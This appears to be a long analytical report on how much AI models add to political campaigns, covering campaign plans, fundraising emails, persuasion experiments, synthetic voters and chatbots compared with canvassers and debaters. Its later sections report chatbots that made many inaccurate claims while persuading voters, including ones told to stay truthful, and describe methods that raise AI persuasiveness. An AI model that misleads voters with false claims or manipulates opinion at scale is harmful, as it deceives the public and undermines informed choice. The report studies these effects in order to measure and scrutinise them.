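Graders may mistake a model's fluent, well-organised prose for good planning. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) found a similar problem with research ideas. Reviewers who saw only the written ideas scored a model's above those of human researchers. After people had carried out the projects, reviewers scored them again on the same ten-point scale. The effectiveness scores fell by 1.879 points for the model's ideas and by 0.052 for the human ones, and the model's ideas ended up behind on all four measures. Research projects differ from council races, and newer models may have better ideas, but a grader who sees only a campaign plan is also judging it before anyone has carried it out.

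Giving every plan the same layout and about the same length would reduce the advantage of polish. Graders may still recognise a model's style, so the researcher should ask them to guess who wrote each plan. If they usually guess correctly, their scores may partly reflect what they think of AI. The practitioners in the message study described earlier could barely predict which messages persuade people, so the graders' experience probably makes them better judges of whether a canvassing schedule is realistic than of the slogan.

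A test with three graders per plan could reliably detect only large differences in quality. Suppose independent graders' scores for the same plan have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale. Two plans' average scores would then have to differ by about 3.2 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With fifty graders per plan, a difference of 0.8 points would be enough.

A brief can favour one side by leaving out what a local person would know. The consultant Caitlin Huxley gave a small demonstration in *Can AI Actually Make Strategic Decisions for Your Campaign Right Now?* (Campaigns & Elections, 2025). She told a chatbot that most of her district lived in apartment complexes that volunteers found hard to reach, and asked for ten ideas. It suggested working with property managers, but in her experience the obstacle was residents who wouldn't open their doors, not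 getting into the building. It also suggested offering people transport to vote, though large complexes are often polling places themselves, and putting up banners and signs, which she thought would not give her the personal contact she wanted.

Huxley then typed in her objections and got a shorter list. She thought one idea on it, texting residents a personal video invitation to a nearby event, might work. She doubted that a first-time candidate would have known what to object to, and she wasn't sure the exercise had saved her any time. Huxley sells her experience to campaigns, and she ran the test once, without giving a person the same task. Her original request was also only two sentences long, and a consultant given the same request with no chance to ask questions might have produced much the same list.

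The ratings also can't show whether anyone would carry out the plan. A twelve-page plan for 1,800 hours of canvassing may score well and be useless to a candidate with five volunteers. A study could give real first-time candidates either a model or a template, again at random, and count how many planned tasks they complete on time. Comparing their votes would be better, but it would take far more candidates. If vote shares vary between races with a standard deviation of 10 points, a study would need about 390 candidates in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. Adjusting for how each district voted last time would reduce that number.

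### Fundraising emails

Campaigns can measure the results of fundraising emails much more easily than those of plans, because they can record how long each email took to draft and how much it raised. Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024) describes two rounds of trials run in 2023 by Tech for Campaigns, which provides digital help to Democrats in state races. In July, the organisation sent one email in two versions for 16 campaigns. Staff wrote one version alone and the other with Google's Bard (now Gemini). From late September to early November, it sent a batch of 25 emails for four campaigns for the Virginia House, in human-only and ChatGPT-assisted versions. A person reviewed and edited every AI-assisted email.

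The emails written with Bard raised 3.5 times as much money per hour of work as the human-only versions, and those written with ChatGPT raised 4.4 times as much. Ratios like these can come entirely from saved time. If staff spend four hours writing an email that raises $1,000, then use ChatGPT to write another in 55 minutes that also raises $1,000, the ratio is 4.4 even though the second email raised no more than the first. The campaign has saved about three hours of staff time, which is valuable only if somebody uses it.

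A later test gave a smaller figure. Tech for Campaigns' *2024 Initial Impact Report* compares human-only drafts with drafts from the organisation's own system, which combined language models with six years of its data. The system cut drafting time by an average of 34% while maintaining the rates at which people opened emails, clicked on links and donated. If the money raised also stayed the same, campaigns would raise about 1.5 times as much per hour of drafting. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since drafting may be only part of the work counted in 2023. But the later figure is explicitly for drafting time saved, which makes it a safer basis for an estimate. A campaign that spends three hours drafting each of 25 emails would save about 25.5 hours, worth about $640 at $25 an hour.

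Tech for Campaigns built the system it was testing, and its report gives no margin of error. Other figures come from organisations with a more direct interest. Higher Ground Labs, for example, helped bring to market Quiller, an AI tool for fundraising emails. Its *2024 Progressive AI Lab Report* says that a candidate for mayor of Bowling Green, Kentucky, raised $22.22 per minute of work with Quiller and $8.33 without it. Results from one campaign also can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of timing, since donors may give more as an election approaches.

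The same report credits the tools that Higher Ground supported with saving 21,000 hours and $16 million in 2024. That is about $760 an hour, far more than campaigns pay their staff, so the $16 million must include something besides wages, such as vendor fees. If so, the estimate depends on a baseline in which the campaigns would really have paid those fees. The report also makes a more modest claim that is easier to believe, which is that a tool for finding donors saved more than 6,000 hours across more than 100 smaller campaigns, or about 60 hours each.

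An example from outside politics shows how changing the baseline can make a product look better than it is. BlueLena, a company that helps local newsrooms raise money, used AI to draft their year-end appeals and had people edit them. According to BlueLena's *How AI Helped Local Newsrooms Save Time and Drive Results* (2025), this took three hours per newsroom instead of the usual 13 for a custom campaign, and the share of people who gave was 62.5% higher than with generic templates the year before. BlueLena thus compared the time spent with custom campaigns but the results with templates. Templates probably take less than three hours to fill in, so a newsroom that switched from them may have raised more money by spending more time. Donors may also have been more generous that year for other reasons.

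The largest gain may go to candidates who would otherwise send no email. Mike Nellis, co-founder of Quiller, said in the Campaigns & Elections article *Why This Wasn't an AI Election for Campaigns* that some of the municipal officials he works with could not have run an email programme without it. Nellis has an interest in saying so, but in the same interview he rated AI's overall impact on the 2024 election at "a two or a three out of 10".

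### Other staff work

Consultants may find models more useful for staff work than for writing emails. In the American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 38% named drafting proposals and internal documents among the most valuable uses and 37% named summarising large amounts of text, against 20% for writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals. The value of an internal summary is harder to measure than that of a fundraising email, because a summary doesn't directly bring in donations.

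Interviews give some idea of how campaigns use language models, but not of how many hours the models save. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025), a Center for Democracy & Technology report, draws on 20 interviews with consultants, vendors and others from both parties and the technology industry, held between October and December 2024. The interviewees described political use of generative AI as still at an early stage. The more adventurous experiments mostly brought publicity. Three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and a Pennsylvania legislative candidate used a synthetic voice to call voters. All four received plenty of news coverage but lost their races.

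Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* reports earlier interviews, from the first months of 2024, that suggest one reason for slow progress. Some participants said that campaigns have no permanent staff and no lasting arrangements for training. A company that spends six months teaching its employees to use a model can benefit for years, but a campaign that starts the same training in April has to dissolve in November, soon after the training ends.

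Models don't always save time. In the advertising trials mentioned above, Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) examined whether AI could save time and money without making ads less persuasive, and concluded "Yes, but not always". One approach took only two hours of work, but agencies with less AI experience benefited less.

In Wisecup (2026), *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better*, the ad maker Trent Wisecup writes that AI has added significant hours to his week and improved his work. He says he used to spend about five minutes producing a script that a client would approve. Now he has Gemini, which he has given 125 of his award-winning advertisements, grade each important script until it earns an A, and then he gets a second grade from Claude. For big campaigns, he also tests the script on simulated voters. He may be right that his work is better, but his evidence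 is largely the models' grades, and he is promoting his services. A client who pays a fixed fee pays nothing for his extra hours, so the uplift for that client depends entirely on whether the scripts persuade more people.

Some of the largest reported savings come from campaigns that built their own software. At Higher Ground's June 2026 event, practitioners described a California congressional campaign whose two engineers used AI to help build a system for canvassing, phone calls, events and data analysis. The campaign made 1.5 million calls at roughly a quarter of the usual cost per call, but few council candidates have two engineers. The digital strategist Colin Delany argues more generally in *AI is Not an 'I Win' Button* that a small team can use AI to do the work of a much larger one, but needs to know enough about politics to decide what the work should be. Delany trains campaigns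 for a living, so he too has a reason to stress expertise, though the results from Kenya give his argument some support.

Giving routine work to a model may also deprive junior staff of training, which a count of hours saved would miss. A Democratic consultant in Campaigns & Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI* worried that junior staff learn the business by doing the dull tasks that campaigns now give to AI. A single campaign can ignore this because it will end before the loss matters, but a party that expects to hire experienced managers in ten years probably shouldn't ignore it.

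The value of saved hours depends on how a campaign spends them. *AI experimentation is high risk, high reward for low-profile political campaigns* (Associated Press, 2024, republished by ABC 17 News) describes a Georgia state House candidate named Cook, who used AI to produce articles, images and podcast episodes. He said the savings had let him attend more events and knock on more doors. He and his wife visited 4,500 doors, though nobody knows how many they would have visited without AI. At the 15 doors an hour assumed earlier, the 25 hours saved on a season of fundraising emails would be enough to visit about 375 doors.

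## Testing AI-written messages against professional ones

A model that drafts a leaflet in a minute saves a council candidate time, but it wins her votes only if the leaflet persuades more readers than the one she would otherwise have sent. Researchers have compared AI-written and human-written messages in survey experiments since GPT-3, mostly using short policy arguments. Models from 2023 and 2024 roughly matched the human writers, though few of the tests were large enough to detect a small difference.

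### How to run the comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model or a consultant writes better arguments for a new bus line. Both get the same position to argue, the same facts and a limit of 200 words. Without the limit, the model might write 600 words and win by including more arguments than a leaflet has room for. The researcher should collect several messages from several consultants, and several from the model, because comparing one message from each wouldn't show which kind of writer is generally better.

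Participants first rate their support for the bus line from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to read a consultant's message, a model's message or nothing, and everyone answers the question again. If support rises by 1 point in the group that read nothing, by 6 in the consultants' group and by 7 in the model's group, the consultants' effect is 5 points, the model's effect is 6 and the uplift is 1. The researcher could calculate the uplift without the no-message group, but needs that group to tell whether the uplift is a large or small part of the model's whole effect.

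Asking the question beforehand makes the test much more precise. Views on the bus line might have a standard deviation of 30 points, but most of that variation existed before anyone read a message. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of about 0.87, the residual standard deviation, which first answers don't explain, is only 15 points. Some participants may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, but that should shrink the effects of both kinds of message about equally.

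### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that ratings of how persuasive a message seems may overstate success, because participants give the answer they think is expected or respond to a hypothetical situation. A supporter of the bus line may also call a message very persuasive when it couldn't have raised her support any further, while an opponent may dislike the same message and still move from 20 to 25. Asking professionals instead doesn't solve the problem, since their predictions barely beat chance in the study described earlier.

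Attitudes are an imperfect guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people and found that conversations with AI led some participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But they found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. Written messages may differ from conversations, but a campaign choosing between two fundraising emails would do better to compare the donations each brings in than its effect on opinions.

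### How many participants a test needs

The standard formula for comparing two groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × residual SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. With a residual SD of 15 points and a difference of 1 point, each group needs about 3,500 people (2 × 7.84 × 225).

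| Difference to detect | People per group, asked before and after (SD 15) | People per group, asked only after (SD 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,500 | 14,100 |
| 2 points | 880 | 3,500 |
| 5 points | 140 | 560 |

A study with 200 people per group would miss a real 3-point lead for the model's messages over the consultants' about half the time, even if it measured attitudes before and after. If the consultants' messages had an effect of 6 points, that lead would make the model's messages 50% more effective. A result of "no significant difference" in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good. To show that they are equally good to within 1 point, a researcher would need about 3,900 people per group, even if the messages really were equally effective.

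The number of messages tested matters as well as the number of people who read them. Suppose the true effects of one writer's messages vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of three messages would typically miss the writer's true average by about 1.2 points however many people read them, and only testing more messages would reduce that error.

### Experiments with lay writers and consultants

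Bai and colleagues (2023) compared messages written by models with messages written by lay people recruited online. Hölbling and colleagues list two of these comparisons, one of GPT-3 with 600 participants and one of GPT-3.5 with 1,008. The messages were under 200 words, and participants rated their support for a policy on a 101-point scale. The models wrote about as persuasively as the lay people. If half of the 600 participants in the GPT-3 comparison read each kind of message and the residual SD was 15, the difference had a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Lay writers are a weak baseline for a Senate campaign but a realistic one for a council candidate who relies on a volunteer.

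Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard for GPT-4 in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. They asked eight consultants from American political firms for messages of under 200 words, three for each side of three issues. GPT-4 got almost the same instruction, but with a target of 187 words, the consultants' average. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, read either one message on each issue or nothing, then reported their views. The table shows how much further GPT-4's ordinary messages moved opinion than the consultants' did.

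| Position argued | GPT-4's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response to pandemics | 6.3 |
| American elections are mostly rigged | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics | 1.5 |
| American elections are mostly not rigged | 0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 |

GPT-4 led by an average of 4.6 points on the three right-leaning positions and 0.8 on the three left-leaning ones. All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so they don't seem to have made less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. A Republican candidate would normally hire a Republican consultant, so the left-leaning positions in the last three rows are the fairer comparison. The reported significance levels imply a margin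 of error of 2 to 3 points for each of these, so GPT-4 could have been slightly better or slightly worse than the consultants.

The consultants also worked under unusual conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that professionals may rarely write messages of 8 to 12 sentences, and that they often work in teams for weeks. The experiment may therefore understate what a well-funded campaign gets from its firm. It better represents a small campaign that pays a consultant for an afternoon's writing. For that campaign, the model would be far cheaper even if its messages were only as good as the consultant's.

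Larger models were not much better at writing persuasive political messages in 2024. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, tested 720 messages of about 200 words from 24 models on ten issues, with 25,982 participants. An average-sized model in the sample moved opinion by 5.8 points (interval 4.1 to 7.5). On the fitted curve, a tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, but much of this gain seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the smallest models often failed to do. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run on a good home computer.

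No model in that experiment significantly beat the human messages. These were a strong baseline in one way, because researchers had written all ten for an earlier study and had already found them persuasive. But there was only one per issue, and only about 1,300 people read them, so the comparison could easily have missed a model's lead of a point or two.

Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that making models larger would soon stop making single messages more persuasive. They based this on models from 2024 that had simple prompts and no training in persuasion. AI companies have since improved their models in other ways, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than short advocacy videos, at least in conversation.

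Combining studies does not remove the problem of old models. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between models and people (0.02 SD, p = 0.53). On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be half a point in the models' favour. But results varied widely between studies, and five of the twelve estimates came from conversations. The other seven tested single messages, all using models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and two relied on ratings of persuasiveness. The average fairly summarises research up to May 2025 but is a weak guide to a model released in late 2026.

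*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared social media posts by GPT-4.5 and human writers asking for donations to charity, and the model's posts did better. The human writers in one experiment had academic training in behavioural science, and those in the other were lay Americans with a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. Each participant read six posts, rated them, and could give away part of a 10-cent bonus. The stakes were tiny, and neither group of writers raised money for a living, so the result does not establish an advantage over professional fundraisers. But it suggests that the ties found in 2023 may understate what newer models can do.

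### Tailoring messages to individuals

A model can write a different email for every voter on a list, which would be impractical for human writers. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether this tailoring helps in an experiment with 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote some messages using the reader's demographic and political details and others without them. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that chance could explain.

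Other experiments also found little benefit from tailoring messages to readers. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes one in which a model argued against each participant's existing opinion. Some participants read a generic paragraph making the strongest case the model could write, and others read a version adapted to them, which was not much more persuasive. In the consultant experiment, GPT-4 also wrote messages in the language of the reader's own party. Compared with its ordinary messages, these moved opinion about 1.2 points more when they argued for a position and about 1.3 points less when they argued against one. Neither difference was statistically significant, and readers identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time.

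*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), however, cites several studies in which personalisation made messages more persuasive. The studies may disagree partly because they compare different things. A message written for young renters may persuade them because it is tailored to them, or because it would work equally well on anyone. To help separate these explanations, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* included "falsely personalized" posts alongside personalised and generic ones. The model outperformed the human writers across these levels of personalisation, so its advantage did not depend on tailoring.

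Campaigns already tailor messages by hand, for example by sending one leaflet to renters and another to homeowners. A model's uplift is therefore the gain from using 5,000 versions instead of two or three, which is probably smaller than the gain from using 5,000 instead of one. It could still be worthwhile for email, where an extra version costs almost nothing, as long as the campaign's data are accurate. A childless voter who gets an email about her children's school may trust the candidate less.

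### Labelling messages as AI-written

Early research suggested that readers might discount text they know a model wrote, so disclosure could cancel any gain in quality. *I understand your perspective* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which participants often judged AI-written vaccination messages more persuasive than human ones, except when the messages carried an AI label. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* also cites studies in which disclosure reduced trust.

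Labeling a message as AI-written can lower people's opinion of it without making it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies, telling some that the author was an AI model, some that it was a human expert, and others nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. An AI label on a leaflet about bus fares might therefore do little to weaken it, though voters could react differently to one on a personal letter from a candidate.

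People can suspect that AI wrote a message even when it has no label. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the consultant experiment who had probably written the messages, 25% of those who had read only consultants' messages chose an AI language model. That was the most common of the eight possible answers for both human and AI messages, so a campaign that pays for human writing can't count on voters noticing.

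### The gain from testing many variants

Even if a model's average message is no better than a consultant's, a campaign can ask for ten versions and use the best. The expected gain over an average message is:

gain = factor for the number of messages × SD of their true effects × √(share of the variance in test results that is real)

For ten messages, the factor is about 1.54, the number of standard deviations by which the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean, on average. If the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and testing is perfect, the best message beats the average by about 1.5 points. If half the variance in the test results is noise, the message that tests best has often just been lucky, and the expected gain falls to 1.54 × 1 × √0.5, or about 1.1 points.

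With a residual SD of 15, that much noise corresponds to 225 participants per message. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at $2.50 per participant. Testing ten messages would therefore require 2,250 participants and cost about $5,600, many times the cost of generating them with a model.

If a campaign tests more messages for the same $5,600, fewer participants read each one. The table shows the expected gain when the campaign divides 2,250 participants among different numbers of messages.

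| Messages tested | Participants per message | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 225 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 112 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.92 |

Going from ten messages to fifty makes the result slightly worse. Keeping 225 readers for each of the fifty would raise the gain to about 1.6 points, but testing would then cost about $28,000. A candidate who can't afford to test gains nothing from having ten leaflets, because picking one by guesswork will, on average, give her an average leaflet.

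### How much real campaign messages vary

The 1-point SD in these examples is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the actual SD from 146 experiments on more than 600 video advertisements for Democratic campaigns in 2018 and 2020. They separated real differences between advertisements from sampling noise, and the archive contained every relevant test, so campaigns could not leave out the failures. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* later corrected the 2018 SD from 1.5 to 1.4 points. The table applies the formula to the study's estimates for voting intentions, assuming ten advertisements and a residual SD of 15.

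| Races | Average effect (points) | SD of true effects | Gain with perfect testing | Gain with 225 people per advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In the 2020 presidential race, a test of this size would have been little better than choosing an advertisement at random. Reducing the noise to half the variance would have required 2,500 people per advertisement, or $62,500 to test ten. All the gains in the table come from survey experiments and have not been discounted for smaller effects in the field.

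Messages about policy probably vary more than advertisements for candidates. In the experiment with 24 models, the estimated standard deviation between messages was 3.4 points. But some of those messages were incoherent or argued for the wrong side, so the figure is too high for a current model, which rarely makes such mistakes. Ten drafts from one prompt may also resemble each other closely. A campaign that wants variety should ask for different arguments, such as lower fares, cleaner air and shorter journeys, instead of ten wordings of the same one.

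No simple rule can replace testing. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as an angry tone, a female speaker or specific facts predicted which advertisements worked, and the results differed from one set of races to another. A candidate can tell a model to write an enthusiastic script with two policy facts, but nobody knows in advance whether that instruction suits her race.

Cheap variants should matter more for video than for text. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that one advertisement costs $15,000 to produce, so ten would cost $150,000 to make and only $5,600 to test with 225 people each. If AI could make acceptable video for a tenth of the price, a campaign with a fixed budget could try many more ideas. A professional writer might charge $300 for a leaflet, so getting ten for free would save $3,000, about a third of the combined cost of writing and testing.

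Large campaigns benefit most from testing. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, it added about 1,600 votes for a campaign with $1 million to spend on advertising and about 15,200 for one with $5 million. The simulations assume that differences between advertisements shrink in the field by the same proportion as the average effect, an assumption Hewitt and colleagues say nobody has tested. These gains come from testing, which campaigns can do without AI. Swayable, the company that ran the tests in the archive, says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it worked for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. For campaigns that already test, the model's uplift is only the value of the extra variants.

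### Simulated voters as test audiences

Testing would become almost free if a model could stand in for the participants. A campaign describes a voter, such as a 58-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, asks the model how she would answer after reading a leaflet, and repeats this for thousands of invented voters. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes the appeal of examining people of every age, religion and region without talking to any of them. The ad maker Trent Wisecup already tests scripts for big campaigns this way.

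The best evidence in favour comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. It covers 70 survey experiments in the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. The two were strongly correlated, even for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85.

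If simulated and true effects had a correlation of 0.85 for ten leaflets, and the true effects had an SD of 1 point, choosing the leaflet with the highest simulated effect would gain about 1.3 points, compared with 1.1 points from the $5,600 test on real people. But the 70 experiments covered very different subjects and treatments, and it is easier to tell a strong treatment from a weak one than to rank ten leaflets about the same bus line. Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 "megastudies", large experiments that each compare many treatments, which are closer to a campaign's problem. The correlations there were lower, about the same as for pooled expert forecasts.

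With a correlation of 0.3, the gain would be about 0.5 points. A campaign could get the same gain for about $550 by testing each leaflet on 22 real readers. A gain of that size would still be a bargain for a candidate who has no money for testing, but it would be no substitute for a proper test.

The size of the predicted effects is less reliable than their order. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. A campaign could still use such predictions to choose the best of ten leaflets, because doubling every effect leaves the order unchanged, but the error matters a great deal when deciding whether to send a leaflet at all or estimating how many votes it will win.

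Simulated voters are weaker still as a replacement for polls. The Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that they tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A campaign that used them to compare leaflets for renters and homeowners might therefore overestimate the value of tailoring. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that, across 14 races, synthetic data typically missed the winning margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that result. A method could also predict margins badly and still rank messages well.

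The most sensible use of simulated voters is to narrow the choice of messages before testing them on people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated samples unreliable as replacements for human ones and proposes combining a model's predictions with human data. Bickley reports that GPT-4's and people's forecasts together were more accurate than either alone. Suppose a campaign has a model write fifty leaflets, keeps the ten that simulated voters rate highest, and tests those on 2,250 real people. If the leaflets' true effects have an SD of 1 point and the simulated results correlate with them at only 0.3, the expected gain is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 from testing ten unscreened leaflets. Participants cost $5,600 either way.

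## Testing AI conversations against canvassers, debaters and advertisements

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can reply to a voter who thinks a new bus line will raise her taxes. Campaigns already pay people to hold such conversations on doorsteps, by phone and by text message, so a chatbot's uplift depends on how it compares with them. In typed conversations with paid participants, recent models have been more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Their advantage seems to come largely from how much they write, and most of the effect disappears within a year.

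### Candidates and policies

Two large sets of experiments appeared together in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the first, by Hause Lin and colleagues. More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be polite and factual, and to fit its case to the person's stated preferences. The conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, with larger effects on people who initially opposed that candidate. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, where the effect reached double digits.

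The second set, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, covered 19 models, 707 British political issues and 76,977 participants. People rated a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, roughly three times the effect on support for Trump and Harris.

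Voters in 2024 already knew a lot about both candidates, while few people in Massachusetts had probably thought much about psychedelic drugs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. A choice between candidates also combines many issues. A chatbot might convince a Trump supporter that Harris has the better housing policy, but the supporter might still vote for Trump because they prefer him on taxes and have always voted Republican.

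The 2016 presidential advertisements described earlier moved ratings of the candidates by the equivalent of about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. The chatbots' effect was about twice as large, but the participants, candidates and questions all differed.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A conversation usually persuades people more than a single message. In the 19-model study, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion 2.9 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their experiment was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of 3 points. The conversations in the 19-model study took nine minutes on average, far longer than reading 200 words, so some of the gain may come from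 the extra time spent on the subject.

The size of the model mattered less than how it was trained after its initial learning from text. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025, differed by about 3 points because OpenAI had changed this later training. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best, and sent only that one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of models that anyone can download, and made a small model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or propagandist with modest resources could use the same method.

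The most effective of eight sets of instructions told the model to use facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Adapting the conversation to the individual added only 0.4 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

More claims also meant more errors. Across the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points and made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. A campaign that held 1,000 such conversations would send voters about 6,750 inaccurate claims, more than any volunteer could realistically check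 beforehand.

The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the election experiments, most claims were accurate, but chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate ones, despite instructions to stick to the truth. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) adds that an argument with accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out.

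### AI against canvassers and debaters

None of these results measures a model's uplift over a human persuader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured it in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026. British participants rated one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a randomly assigned model or human persuader, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

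The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They chose the best amateurs through a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers, keeping 87 of the top performers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The four best persuaders in each group won £250 to £1,000, except among the randomly chosen workers, where the top tenth won £10 each.

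| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | £12 an hour | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |

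The 95% confidence interval for AI's lead was 4.3 to 7.5 points over the canvassers and 3.1 to 6.1 over the debaters, so chance is very unlikely to explain either lead. Even the most persuasive individual among the workers and debaters had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below AI. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the different groups of people.

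Few campaigns could hire world-champion debaters to send text messages, so a council candidate who relies on volunteers is closer to the first row of the table, where AI's lead was 8.2 points. AI's advantage in volume is even larger. At 14 minutes each, 1,000 conversations would take one volunteer about 233 hours, while a model could hold them all in an afternoon if the voters agreed to take part.

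Some features of the experiment put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. They also couldn't paste in text, which kept them from using AI, but a volunteer who texts voters for a real campaign can paste in prepared answers. The canvassers were used to talking to people in person, and all the persuaders were strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as a neighbour who volunteers for the candidate.

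The researchers also tested whether people could learn from the AI that had beaten them. They invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and see what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). They trailed the AI in the same study by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

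### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In another condition, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' speed and cut its messages to about the same length as theirs. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

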